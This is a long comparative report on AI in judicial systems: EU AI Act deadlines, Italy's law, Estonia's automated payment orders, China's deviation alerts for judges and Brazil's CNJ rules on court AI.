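The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation applied from 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for court software and the other uses in Annex III.

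Most of the technical standards are still missing. A provider that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk AI, on how providers manage quality. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

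Courts that already use AI may have longer to comply. The European Commission gives 2 August 2030 as the final date for older systems that providers intended for public authorities. A significant change to a system's design ends this grace period early.

*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the grace period applies to a software product, not to each copy. If one court installs a drafting tool before the cut-off, other courts can adopt the identical product afterwards on the same terms. This rewards vendors that reach the market early and keep their design unchanged. The grace period may matter less for tools built on large language models, because vendors often replace the underlying model, and a replacement could count as a significant change.

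The Omnibus did not postpone the right to an explanation in Article 86, so that right formally began to apply in August 2026. But it did postpone the rule that classifies court software as high-risk. A litigant who asked for an explanation today would therefore face a strong argument that no court software is legally high-risk yet.

### Europe's older charter and Italy's newer law

Judge analytics still has to comply with EU data protection law. A judge's name attached to a ruling is personal data, so a company that profiles judges needs a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the judge's own. That balance depends on the facts, so companies have less certainty than they would under a ban or clear permission.

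CEPEJ's 2018 ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which is not binding, sorts uses into four groups, from those to encourage to those that call for "the most extreme reservations". It puts judge profiling and the prediction of court decisions in the third group, for uses that need more scientific study first.

The charter is more favourable to statistics that help judges examine their own work, provided that only the judge sees them. Under this approach, a private dashboard page could be useful to a judge, but the same figures could become a means of pressure if the court president can see them. The charter's most suspect group includes any system that tries to tie a judge's choices to the mass of colleagues' earlier decisions. This is a much stronger warning about deviation alerts than anything in the AI Act, but courts can ignore it without penalty.

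Italy has turned the principle in recital 61 into an explicit, binding rule of national law. Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025 reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing rulings. The article does not clearly forbid a judge to start from an AI draft, so litigants could dispute whether a judge who signed one unchanged had really made the decision.

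Article 15 also makes the justice ministry responsible for regulating AI that organises court services or simplifies judicial work. Until Italy has fully implemented the AI Act, the ministry must authorise any testing or use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting the national AI authorities. This prevents courts from buying AI tools independently, but it also lets a government department decide which software judges may use. If the ministry approves a tool that summarises evidence, for example, that decision could affect judges' work more than the word "organises" suggests.

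The Italian law does not ban analytics about named judges. A separate article on the professions limits AI to supporting lawyers' work and requires lawyers to tell clients which AI systems they use. An Italian lawyer who chose a court using statistics about a judge would therefore have to tell the client about the software, but would not have to tell the judge or the other side.

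## Estonia: the reported robot judge and automated payment orders

Estonia never built the robot judge it became known for. It has a simplified procedure for undisputed debts of up to €8,000, in which a computer system checks an electronic form and, if the debtor does not respond, can issue a court order that nobody signs. The system does not weigh evidence or predict how a judge would rule.

### How the story spread

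In March 2019 the magazine Wired reported that Estonia was designing a "robot judge" for small claims under €7,000. Cowan's article *Estonia* (2019), published that July in Robotics Law Journal, described the plan. The two sides would upload their documents, the AI would issue a decision, and either side could appeal to a human judge. A pilot on contract disputes was due to start later that year.

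In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (16 February 2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article misleading and said that Estonia's public sector had no such project "or even an ambition". The ministry actually planned to automate the order-for-payment procedure for undisputed debts.

The denial of any ambition to build an AI judge goes too far. Cowan quotes Ott Velsberg, then the government's chief data officer, who said that officials had done a preliminary analysis for one and had discussed starting with "payment procedures", then moving on to larger claims if people trusted the system. Most likely, talk of automating undisputed debts turned into a story about a machine that judges disputed claims. The amount in the story doesn't match the payment order procedure either, because the ceiling for payment orders was €6,400 before 2022, according to NJORD Law Firm's *The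 new year brings changes in the expedited procedure*.

The robot judge story has persisted despite the ministry's denial. *Estonia* (2026), the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's guide to AI in the country's justice system, correctly describes the payment procedure as semi-automated. But its section on cases still reports that Estonia is considering AI decisions in claims under €7,000, four years after the ministry rejected the idea.

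### From claim to court order

Chapter 49 of the *Code of Civil Procedure*, published in the state gazette Riigi Teataja, sets out Estonia's payment order procedure. The European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* adds practical details. One department of Pärnu County Court handles the petitions for the whole country. Creditors can choose an ordinary lawsuit instead.

Suppose a heating firm repairs a boiler for €900 and the customer doesn't pay.

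1. **The firm files a petition online.** It enters the parties' details, the €900, any late interest, and short descriptions of the debt and of the evidence it could produce in a lawsuit. It doesn't have to attach that evidence. It must affirm that the debt is due and that its information is honest, and a deliberate lie may be a crime. Firms can also file through X-tee, the data exchange layer that links Estonian information systems.

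2. **The court checks the petition within ten working days.** The claim must be for a fixed sum and normally arise from a contract. The total must not exceed €8,000, and interest and other extras must not exceed the main debt.

3. **The court sends the customer a proposal for payment.** It comes with a blank objection form and a warning that the court has not fully verified the claim. The customer has 15 days after receiving it to pay or object, or 30 days if the court served it abroad.

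4. **The customer may object without giving reasons.** The case then moves to an ordinary court, where a judge takes over, unless the firm asked in its petition to end the case if the customer objected. If the customer admits owing €500, the court orders payment of that sum and continues with the rest.

5. **If the customer neither pays nor objects, the court issues an order for payment.** The firm can enforce it at once, even before the customer receives it.

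The customer can appeal against the order within 15 days of receiving it, but only on narrow grounds, such as that the claim is evidently unjustified or that the proposal arrived too late through no fault of the customer.

The legal basis for automation is section 489² of the Code, which took effect in May 2014, almost five years before Wired's report. It allows an assistant judge to issue the proposal and the order. It also allows the information system to issue them automatically, without a signature, if the system can verify that the legal conditions are met.

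The law permits more automation than the ministry described in 2022. At that time, court officials still ran the procedure, while the system generated and sent the documents and tracked the deadlines. Staff also checked some data by hand, such as debtors' addresses. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice reports that by March 2026 orders were issued automatically, but people still checked which court had jurisdiction and whether the documents had reached the debtor properly. The check on delivery matters because a debtor who never saw the proposal could not have objected to it.

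According to the ministry, the payment order department handled about half of Estonia's civil cases in 2022. The ministry's statement does not give an objection rate. Even a low rate would not prove that the claims were sound, since the debtors who did not object would include some who ignored or misunderstood the proposal.

Claims for child maintenance follow stricter rules. A parent who objects must give reasons from a fixed list, and a parent who pleads inability to pay must supply evidence about income and property. Someone then has to assess whether the objection is good enough, so these claims are harder to automate fully.

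Latvia is also planning system-generated payment orders. In October 2025, Rieksta-Liepiņa wrote to Estonia on behalf of Latvia's justice ministry to ask what happens when an order that no person made contains an error (Rieksta-Liepiņa, *Urgent*, 2025). Chapter 49 has no separate appeal for automated orders, so the debtor has the same narrow grounds whether a person or the system issued the order.

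### Fixed rules instead of prediction

The main checks don't require AI, since an ordinary program can compare the claim with the €8,000 limit, confirm that the firm has completed every field and count 15 days from delivery. When the ministry listed its machine-learning projects in 2022, it named only the transcription of hearings and the anonymisation of rulings.

A predictive version might learn from past lawsuits over boiler repairs and estimate a 90% chance that the heating firm would win at trial. The existing procedure makes no such estimate, so it avoids the accuracy problems of outcome prediction. But without one, a claim that would almost certainly fail at trial can become an enforceable order if the debtor stays silent.

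Vutt, in a 2011 analysis for Estonia's Supreme Court, explains that a court grants a payment order petition without checking whether the creditor can prove the claim. An early draft of the law would have made the court reject a petition that was not "persuasive", meaning one whose claim would fail even if everything in the petition were true, but Parliament chose to leave that test out. The test would have required a legal assessment of each petition, which is much harder to reduce to fixed rules.

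As long as Estonia's payment order system only follows fixed rules, it probably falls outside the AI Act and the European Commission's strict treatment of AI that drafts payment orders. If Estonia added a language model to read each description of a debt and flag doubtful claims, the system would probably become high-risk. The law would therefore impose heavier duties on software that checked claims than on software that didn't.

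EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person, whether or not the software counts as AI, but national law may authorise them with suitable safeguards. Section 489² provides the authorisation, and the main safeguard is the debtor's right to object. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that the official description of the procedure doesn't expressly state to parties that a decision is produced semi-automatically. A debtor who assumes a judge has already looked at the claim may be less likely to object.

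### Why the courts stopped processing consumer loans

Silence is weak evidence that a debtor agrees with a claim. Some debtors don't understand the proposal, and others don't know that the law gives them a defence. Tarvis and Volens (2025), in *Krediidivõimelisuse hindamise kohustuse täitmise kontroll maksekäsu kiirmenetluses*, quote a 2014 warning from Estonia's Supreme Court. The court said that people who take out quick loans typically know little about the law, so the rule against immoral contracts might fail to protect many of the people it should. The court thought that an explicit limit on interest and official supervision of lenders would work better.

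Since 2018 the Code has barred payment orders for consumer contracts if the annual cost of credit exceeds a legal maximum or the late interest is more than three times the statutory rate. Limits like these suit an automated procedure because comparing two numbers is much easier for a program than deciding whether a contract is immoral.

Other consumer protections depend on documents that the court never receives. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2026) analysed courts' duty under EU law to check on their own initiative, even in payment-order cases, whether a contract's standard terms are unfair and whether the lender properly assessed the borrower's ability to repay. *Effective Protection of Consumers by the UCTD in Order for Payment Procedure* (2020) had already pointed out that sellers could quite easily avoid any check on their standard terms because courts did not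 have to demand evidence.

Estonian judges eventually decided that the payment order procedure was unsuitable for consumer credit. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that the courts and the payment order department agreed to stop processing these claims for the time being. Kai Härmand, who heads the civil division of Harju District Court, said that lenders were giving loans to people who should not receive them, and that by issuing orders on such loans, "we're just creating more debtors".

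The suspension shows that a small, undisputed claim can still need a judge. The procedure selects claims by their size and the debtor's failure to object, but neither shows whether a lender checked that the borrower could afford the loan. Full automation is easier to defend when the legal test depends only on facts that a system can verify, such as whether a deadline has passed.

The government has responded by putting more pressure on creditors. Regulation no. 18 of the Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs (2025) lets the ministry bar a creditor that has submitted false or incomplete data from filing through X-tee for three years. This may deter careless bulk filing, but the ministry can act only if someone notices the bad data, and the court does not ask for the evidence that would expose it.

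The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, also announced plans to screen loan applicants with AI, while a register of people's existing loans was in development. Screening could prevent some bad loans that would otherwise end up in court. It would also add prediction to a process that had none, since the software would estimate whether an applicant can repay. The AI Act generally treats assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk, under a separate entry from the one for courts.

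### Contested cases and the plans to 2030

If the customer replies that the boiler still leaks, the petition's fields do not contain enough information to settle the dispute. A judge, rather than the automated procedure, must decide whether the repair was defective, perhaps after hearing an expert, and how much to deduct from the bill.

Those cases are getting slower. Civil lawsuits decided on their substance took an average of 385 days in 2025, up from 372 the year before, according to a report to parliament by Estonia's chief justice, Villu Kõve (2026), *Ülevaade kohtukorralduse, õigusemõistmise ja seaduste ühetaolise kohaldamise kohta*. The clearance rate for civil cases in the county courts was 92%, so the backlog grew. After visiting courts in Norway and Ireland, Kõve found it embarrassing that simple hearings in their worn-out courthouses could resolve cases far more efficiently than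 Estonia's digital procedure.

Estonian courts so far use AI mainly for support work, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. Salme, a speech recognition program, transcribes hearings with a reported accuracy of about 92%, and clerks correct the text. Krat removes personal data from rulings. An assistant that summarises one document at a time is being tested in the digital case file system. There is also an exploratory pilot of software that could extract facts from crime reports or answer questions such as how large the average civil claim was in a given year.

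The first phase of the courts' development plan for 2024–2030 covers routine work such as translation and calculating fees, along with some help with drafting. In the second phase, AI would manage simpler procedures, analyse evidence and draft decisions, especially in standardised cases. Judges would keep final responsibility. The second-phase tools would be much more involved in decisions than today's payment system is, and those that analyse evidence or draft decisions would probably be high-risk under the AI Act.

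The Code makes the justice ministry responsible for the payment-order database, which the courts use under its rules. But in 2026 the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed an act that gives strategic management of the court system to a council of courts and day-to-day support to a new court administration service. If responsibility for software moves with these tasks, the executive will have less influence over the tools that judges use.

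Estonia has no binding national rules specifically for AI in courts. Viljar Peep, who manages judicial reform at the justice ministry, said in July 2025 that nobody really knew how legal professionals were using general AI tools. However, a statute specifies what the automated payment order system may issue and how a debtor can object.

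## China: similar-case search and warnings to judges who deviate

Chinese courts use predictive software to monitor their own judges. The software finds earlier rulings in similar cases, and in some courts it also estimates the usual result and issues a deviation alert if the judge's draft differs too much. National rules require judges to search for similar cases in certain situations, but the alerts vary from court to court. The national rules do not go nearly as far as a widely repeated press claim from 2022 that Chinese judges must consult AI before ruling and explain in writing if they reject its advice.

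### Like judgments for like cases

China's courts mainly apply statutes, and earlier rulings generally don't bind them, so two judges can read the same vague provision differently. The Supreme People's Court wants to reduce such differences through a policy of "similar judgments for similar cases". Du (2019), in *Similar Judgments for Similar Cases*, explains that judges should apply the same criteria as in earlier rulings by their own court and the court above it, and in cases chosen for guidance. Supervising trials was a stated aim of the policy from the start.

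The annual report on technology in China's courts, *中国法院信息化发展报告* (2017), gives a more practical reason for using software. According to the report, a judge can know only a limited number of cases, and warning judges whose rulings deviate helps courts across the country decide similar cases alike.

In July 2020 the Supreme People's Court told judges nationwide when they must search for similar cases. Library of Congress' *China* (2020) lists four situations:

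- Someone has proposed sending the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee.
- The legal principles are unclear, or courts have not yet settled on one.
- A court president or division head orders a search as part of supervising the case.
- Other relevant circumstances call for one.

Judges therefore don't have to search in every case, as *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (Supreme People's Court Monitor blog, 2020) points out. But under the third situation, a superior can demand a search even when the judge sees no need for one.

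The judge looks first at "guiding cases" selected by the Supreme People's Court, then at that court's model cases and its own judgments, then at provincial high court cases, and finally at rulings of the next higher court and the judge's own court. The judge may stop after finding a similar case at any level. Only guiding cases carry formal weight. Courts "should refer to" them unless a later law conflicts with them, so a single guiding case can outweigh a hundred ordinary rulings that went the other way. Because the judge is searching for authority, the search does not necessarily show how courts usually decide.

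The judge must record which platform they searched, how they searched and how they used the results. The parties can't read this record if it is in the trial report, which is confidential. The parties can test the judge's research by submitting cases themselves. If a party submits a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court referred to it and why. The court can respond to other submitted cases less formally, for example by explaining its view at a hearing.

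Since 2024, judges who carry out a similar-case search must also check the People's Court Case Database. It held 4,338 edited cases after ten months, according to Finder's *Update on the People's Court Case Database*. Finder consulted an informal sample of judges from major cities, who found the database helpful but too small. One complained that the summaries left out too many facts, making it hard to tell whether a case is similar.

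### From the case file to a warning

The following example combines features of several Chinese systems. A judge is sentencing a man for theft.

1. **The software extracts the main features of the case.** It reads the digital file and records the value of the goods, the confession and any earlier convictions. Papagianneas (2024), in *Smart Courts, Smart Justice?*, describes a national system called Faxin that condenses such details into a "portrait" of the case.

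2. **It retrieves earlier rulings with similar features.** Faxin ranks them by authority, with guiding cases first, and also shows the judge the relevant laws.

3. **It estimates the usual result.** Here, the software predicts a sentence of 12 months.

4. **It compares the judge's draft with the prediction.** The judge has drafted a sentence of 18 months. A platform at the high court of Jiangsu province calculates a "deviance ratio" from the predicted and actual sentences, according to Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *China* (2025). If the ratio is the gap divided by the predicted sentence, it is 50% here.

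5. **It issues a deviation alert if the ratio exceeds a fixed threshold.**

6. **The judge revises the sentence, explains it or takes the matter to a superior.** Luo, in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, reports that judges must justify a deviation to court leaders before proceeding. Some platforms also propose a "correction".

With an alert threshold of 30%, a judge could depart from a predicted six-month sentence by less than two months, but from a ten-year sentence by three years. The threshold would also catch many ordinary rulings. If sentences for comparable thefts followed a bell curve around the prediction, with a standard deviation of 25%, about 23% of them would trigger an alert, even if every judge had good reasons for the sentence.

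The software can also mistake a relevant difference between cases for an inconsistency. If it misses that a thief repaid the victim, a properly lenient sentence will look like a deviation. And if judges move their sentences towards the prediction in response, those sentences become data for later predictions. The rulings would then look more consistent, even if the original prediction was wrong.

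### The 206 system

The best-known Chinese system for criminal cases is Shanghai's 206 system, which the city's high court developed with the AI company iFlytek. More than 400 officials from the courts, prosecution service and police advised about 300 of the company's staff. The system is now in its fourth version.

One of its functions is to check whether the file contains all the evidence the case requires. Official media presented the software as a remedy for wrongful decisions caused by weak or illegal evidence, poor examination of evidence and differences between officials. Confirming that a confession is in the file does not show how the police obtained it, so a Shanghai police officer was too optimistic in saying in 2019 that the software made it impossible for police to create false evidence or leave evidence out.

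The system also predicts sentences. It extracts from earlier cases the statutory punishment, the benchmark sentence, the sentence the court finally imposed and the circumstances that affected that sentence. It then recommends a sentence for the new case. The European Chinese Law Research Hub's *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (2026) adds that the system suggests whether to detain a suspect.

The evidence checks could strengthen judges, because Chinese courts are administratively weaker than the police and find it hard to contest police evidence. Papagianneas notes that the system gave police and prosecutors more work, and that they resisted. But if prosecutors and judges rely on the same software's predictions, a judge who agrees with the prosecutor's proposed sentence may just be repeating the same estimate, in which case the agreement is a weaker check than it seems.

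Courts in Anhui, Guizhou, Henan and several other provinces have adopted similar systems from iFlytek, but the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice cautions that not all Chinese courts are equally equipped.

### The claim that every judge must consult AI

In 2022 The Decoder, citing the South China Morning Post, reported that Chinese judges were supposed to consult an AI system before passing sentence and had to issue a written statement if they rejected its advice. In the Post's own article, *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, Chen reported that AI had a role in every verdict.

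The story was based on an engineering paper whose lead author, Xu Jianfeng, directed the Supreme People's Court's information centre. In *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe software that can recommend laws and similar cases, help draft documents and correct errors. They mention no duty for judges to consult it or explain rejecting its advice. They say court software is available on every judge's desktop, but that doesn't mean AI influences every verdict.

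The article also exaggerated how much work the system saves judges. Xu and colleagues say it can cut judges' clerical work by more than 30%, but the article reported a cut of over a third in their average workload.

The press claim is hard to reconcile with the national rules, which require a search only in certain situations, allow judges to use ordinary keyword searches, and let them decline AI assistance. The claim may have come from real but narrower duties, such as recording a search or explaining a deviation to a superior.

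| Practice | How far it extends |
|---|---|
| Searching for similar cases in the four listed situations | National rule since 2020 |
| Checking the People's Court Case Database during such a search | National rule since 2024 |
| Issuing deviation alerts | National policy encourages them; Jiangsu has a documented system |
| Justifying deviations to court leaders | Luo reports it from fieldwork and documents |
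| Recommending criminal sentences | Shanghai and various other local courts |
| Consulting AI in every case | No such duty in the 2020 guidance or the 2022 opinions |

### Judges decide and answer for the decision

In December 2022 the Supreme People's Court issued its main policy on AI, the *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Article 5 forbids AI from deciding cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. The person who makes the decision remains responsible for it, and users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

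The same article allows courts to use AI results as a reference for "judicial supervision and management" as well as for deciding cases. Article 10 encourages courts to develop deviation alerts and lists them under management, alongside anti-corruption tools. This limits the value of the right to refuse. A judge may decline to open a sentencing tool, but a court president who runs software that checks every draft could argue that the president is the user, not the judge, and the opinions don't settle this question.

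They also require AI systems to be transparent, mainly by opening them to examination by the relevant authorities. As the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes, they don't specify whether courts must tell the parties that they used AI, which the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. This difference fits the argument in *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) that terms such as "transparency" and "fairness" create an illusion of agreement between Chinese and common-law courts.

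Because the opinions are a policy guideline, not an enforceable regulation, a defendant who suspects that a judge simply copied a predicted sentence would have difficulty relying on them. The opinions also do not limit how courts may respond to an alert. The European Commission's draft guidelines would exempt deviation-detecting software from the AI Act's high-risk duties only under strict conditions, and Brazil's court rules also place such software in a risk class.

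Zhang Jun, president of the Supreme People's Court, repeated the main principle in a report to China's legislature on 9 March 2026. He said that courts must develop AI for trials steadily and prudently, that it must remain assistive, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). The court published another document on AI that September, but it covers disputes about matters such as deepfakes and self-driving cars (Lv, *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance*, 2026). It does not regulate the courts' own software.

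### Shenzhen's caseload figures

Shenzhen's intermediate court built an AI assistance system in 2024 using large language models adapted to legal work. Shenzhen reports that the system covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, including filing, hearings and document preparation.

The court says Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average for Guangdong province. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that courts in dozens more cities will now introduce the AI system.

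The number of cases rose 50%, from 495 to 744. Assuming 250 working days, the daily number rose from about two to three. If judges' working hours stayed the same, the average time per case fell by a third.

These figures do not show that AI caused the increase. The number of cases per judge also rises if more people sue, if judges leave or if the court gives more work to assistants. Suppose a court with 100 judges handles 50,000 cases in a year. The next year it has 90 judges and handles 60,000 cases, most of the extra ones simple. Its average rises by a third, from 500 to 667 cases per judge, without any new software.

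Comparing Shenzhen with the rest of the province doesn't solve this problem, because Shenzhen's 2024 average was already higher than Guangdong's 2025 average of 483. The city's judges may have had different cases or more support before the system had much effect. The system was also launched in 2024, so that year is not a clean baseline.

The caseload figures also don't measure the quality of the rulings, since a judge who signs drafts without checking them can handle more cases than one who reads each file. A useful evaluation would report how often higher courts reversed the rulings, how often judges changed the drafts, and whether the software missed important evidence. Researchers could use the expansion to other cities as a fair test by comparing courts that received the system early with similar courts that received it later.

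### Consistency or conformity

There are good reasons to use deviation alerts. A thief's sentence should not depend on which judge hears the case, and an alert can show an inexperienced judge a precedent they missed. Alerts can also help expose corruption, for example when a judge gives a wealthy defendant an unusually short sentence. Cao (2022) reports in *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* that when the Supreme People's Court issued the 2022 opinions, it also told courts to learn to detect irregularities automatically.

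Searching for similar cases can also improve a judge's reasoning. Yuan Ye, a law student who interned at a branch of the Supreme People's Court in 2018, describes an example on Finder's blog. A judge's assistant cited several high court rulings in support of a proposed result, then refuted a contrary ruling from another branch point by point. National rules did not yet require such searches. Yuan notes that judges at this level have a lot of discretion, so the example may not reflect practice in a busy local court.

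Luo's fieldwork and study of court documents support a more critical view. One provincial high court described a shift "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". At a court in Jiangsu that uses AI to draft whole judgments, judges spoke of "multiple-choice justice" that left them little room to add their own views. Luo found that judges start from a recommended outcome and then look for precedents to justify it. Internal court authorities, not the law, often define which cases count as similar.

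Luo's account shows how judges experience these systems, but it gives no figures on how often alerts appear or how often judges change their rulings as a result. The drafting systems are still experimental. Papagianneas relies mainly on documents, including material on oversight platforms in Jiangxi province and the city of Yibin. These documents can show what courts designed the platforms to do, but they are weaker evidence of how judges respond.

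The China Story's *Smart Courts* says smart-court technology makes courts more efficient and consistent, but warns that it allows more political control over judging. The Jamestown Foundation's *Automation and Digitalization of Justice in China's Smart Court Systems* finds that smart courts vary, but that the general trend is towards more control and supervision. *Automating Fairness?*, by Stern, Liebman and colleagues, suggests that growing interest in governing by algorithm could be linked to attacks on judicial authority around the world.

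The effect of an alert depends largely on who sees it, as with the dashboards that CEPEJ's charter would keep private to the judge. An alert sent to a superior who influences the judge's career puts pressure on the judge even when the rules allow the deviation. Finder reports that courts must count use of the Case Database in judges' performance evaluations, so judges' research habits already affect their careers.

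Holding judges personally responsible for their rulings may increase this pressure. The Supreme People's Court presents this responsibility as a safeguard against machine decisions, but it also makes following the software safer. A judge who imposes the usual sentence and turns out to be wrong can point to many similar rulings, while one who departed from it has to defend the choice alone. Finder suspects that Chinese judges already prefer to respond orally to precedents cited by the parties, to reduce their own risk under the responsibility system.

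Supervision by superiors also does not reliably prevent corruption. A bribed judge can choose a lenient sentence just inside the deviation threshold. If leaders must approve deviations, they gain influence over cases they have not heard, which a corrupt leader could exploit.

### What outsiders can learn about judges

Chinese lawyers also have their own tools, such as Fa Xiaotao, which takes a description of a case, finds similar ones and calculates the shares won and lost. It also shows how many similar cases different courts have handled, which could help a lawyer choose a court. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice doesn't mention any statistics on named judges. The 2022 opinions deal with the courts' own use of AI, so they contain no French-style ban on profiling judges. It is unclear how widely companies sell judge analytics in China.

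Limited access to data may restrict such products more than any explicit ban. The public database China Judgments Online held more than 137 million decisions by November 2022. But Papagianneas reports that the Supreme People's Court began reducing the number of available cases in 2021, and that local courts followed. Papagianneas cites research by Luo and Kellogg that found large-scale removals of criminal and administrative cases, which officials often regard as sensitive. Users now have to register a phone number, and each search shows only the first 600 results.

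The average Shenzhen judge handled more than 600 cases in 2025. Even if the court published a ruling in every case, a single search could not show the judge's full record for the year. The removals are a more serious problem because they are unlikely to be random. If a court withholds its most controversial rulings against the government, the remaining cases could misrepresent how a judge treats claims against the government.

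The People's Court Case Database doesn't show how often a judge or court reaches a particular result, because officials choose its cases as examples for other judges. The entries also leave out case numbers and the parties' names, which makes the original rulings difficult to find.

The courts themselves have much better data. Xu and colleagues report that the courts' internal platform has covered nearly all cases nationwide since August 2015. A court leader may therefore be able to compare a judge with colleagues using records that litigants, journalists and researchers can't see.

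## Brazil: court AI under the rules of the National Council of Justice

In Brazil, the judiciary writes its own rules on AI. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of nearly all Brazilian courts, forbids them to justify a ruling by predicting that someone will reoffend. It treats software that detects departures from a court's usual decisions as low-risk, although such software could put pressure on judges. The rules cover only the courts' own tools, so they don't stop lawyers and companies from studying how named judges decide.

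### A record caseload and a smaller backlog

Brazil's courts had 75.5 million cases pending at the end of 2025, 3.4 million fewer than a year earlier, according to Souza and Cockell's (2026) summary of the CNJ's annual count in *Correio Jurídico*. The courts received 40.9 million new cases during the year, the most since the series began in 2009, and their clearance rate was 110.4%. Of the new cases, 24.7 million were new disputes, and the rest were later stages of existing cases.

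*Morosidade é desafio para o Judiciário* (Campos, 2026) reports that new cases rose 61% over 16 years, while the number of judges rose only 18%, from 13,683 to 16,108. Souza and Cockell give an average of 2,366 closed cases per judge in 2025, compared with 252 in the European countries that CEPEJ monitors. At 250 working days a year, a Brazilian judge closes more than nine cases a day. Many of these are routine, but a judge may still have little time to check a machine's work.

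The backlog shrank mainly because courts closed old tax cases. Pending cases in which governments try to collect unpaid taxes fell by 4.4 million in 2025, more than the total backlog did, so other pending cases rose by about a million. CNJ's *Relatório Gestão* (2025) credits rule changes with closing about 13 million tax cases between October 2023 and July 2025. One change requires judges to close small claims that have been idle for over a year because nobody can find the debtor or anything to seize.

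Another CNJ measure counts decisions instead of closed files. On that measure, courts decided 30.8 million cases in 2025 and received 29.9 million, according to CNJ's *Monitoramento da Estratégia Nacional do Poder Judiciário* (2026). The difference is only about 3%, and a further rise in filings could easily erase it.

### VICTOR, MARIA and APOIA

VICTOR sorts appeals to the Supreme Federal Court, Brazil's highest court. The court hears most constitutional appeals only if they raise a question of "general repercussion", one that matters beyond the two parties. The court numbers each such question, and its answer governs other appeals that raise it. Before VICTOR, staff had to read each file to see which numbered question, if any, it raised.

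The court developed VICTOR with the University of Brasília. The software converts scanned pages into text and divides the file into its separate documents, such as the appeal and the lower court's ruling. It then compares their wording with that of earlier appeals that staff have labelled, and suggests the numbered questions that fit the appeal. The court has said that VICTOR takes five seconds to do a task that takes an employee 44 minutes on average.

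That comparison leaves out the time a person needs to check the result. If checking takes ten minutes, VICTOR saves about 34 minutes per appeal, which is still a large saving. Errors also matter, even though VICTOR does not predict who will win. If it matches an appeal to the wrong question and nobody notices, the court may apply an answer unrelated to the dispute.

The newer tools use large language models to write text. The Supreme Federal Court launched MARIA in December 2024 with three tasks. It uses the justice's written opinion to draft the short summary at the top of a judgment. It also drafts the part of a judgment that recounts the history of an appeal, and makes a first analysis of complaints that a lower court has defied a Supreme Federal Court ruling.

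A justice who has just written an opinion will probably notice a mistake in a summary of it. An account of the case's history is harder to check, because the justice may not have read the whole file. The software could leave out a fact that would have changed the result, as in the hotel dispute.

APOIA began at the federal appeal court based in Rio de Janeiro, and other courts can now use it. It summarises the documents in a case file and drafts text from instructions that judges and staff can save and reuse. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Brazil AI Justice Atlas* lists it with VICTOR among the courts' tools for case management, legal research and predictive analysis.

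### What Resolution 615 forbids

The CNJ first regulated court AI in Resolution 332 of August 2020, which dealt mainly with software for managing cases. It discouraged but did not forbid the use of AI in criminal cases, especially to suggest decisions. Generative AI made those rules look dated, and the CNJ replaced them with *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025*. The new resolution took effect 120 days after publication, and courts had a year from publication to make existing projects comply.

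Resolution 615 may not bind VICTOR and MARIA, the country's best-known court AI tools. The Supreme Federal Court, which uses them, held in 2005 that the CNJ has no authority over it, so the court can probably choose whether to apply the resolution to them.

Article 10 forbids courts to develop or use four kinds of AI:

- Software whose results a person cannot review or change, or that makes its user completely dependent on what it proposes.
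- Software that assesses people's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as part of the reasons for a ruling. The same item forbids courts to base employment rulings on personal profiles.
- Software that ranks people by their behaviour, social situation or personality to judge whether their claims or testimony are plausible.
- Software that uses biometric data, such as facial movements, to recognise emotions.

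An English version, CNJ's *Resolution No. 615/2025* (2025), omits the ban on profiling in employment cases, so foreign readers may miss it.

The ban on predicting reoffending is stricter than the approach in the United States, where courts use pretrial risk scores, or in South Korea, where the Supreme Court plans to assess the risk of reoffending with AI. But the ban refers to predictions used in the reasons for a ruling, so it does not cover a judge who is swayed by a risk score and never mentions it. To respect the purpose of the ban, a court would have to keep such scores away from judges.

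Article 10 cites judicial independence as one reason for its four bans. Only the first ban protects it directly, by prohibiting software that a judge cannot overrule. None of the bans covers software that monitors how judges decide.

### High risk and low risk

The annex to the resolution sorts the permitted uses into two classes. These are the main ones:

| What the software does | Item | Class |
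|---|---|---|
| Identifies people's profiles and patterns of behaviour | HR1 | High |
| Assesses evidence in contested cases | HR2 | High |
| Interprets facts as crimes | HR3 | High |
| Reaches conclusions on how the law applies to the facts, including damages | HR4 | High |
| Identifies faces or other biometric features to monitor behaviour | HR5 | High |
| Summarises documents and groups cases | LR1 | Low |
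| Detects decision patterns, deviations from them and relevant precedents | LR2 | Low |
| Gives judges management reports and legal analytics | LR3 | Low |
| Drafts supporting text for rulings | LR4 | Low |

High-risk software must meet extra conditions. Where technically possible, the court must use representative data and keep automatic logs of how the software operates. It must also assess the effects on fundamental rights, publish the conclusions and submit the software to regular audits. Low-risk software needs only registration, human supervision and periodic review.

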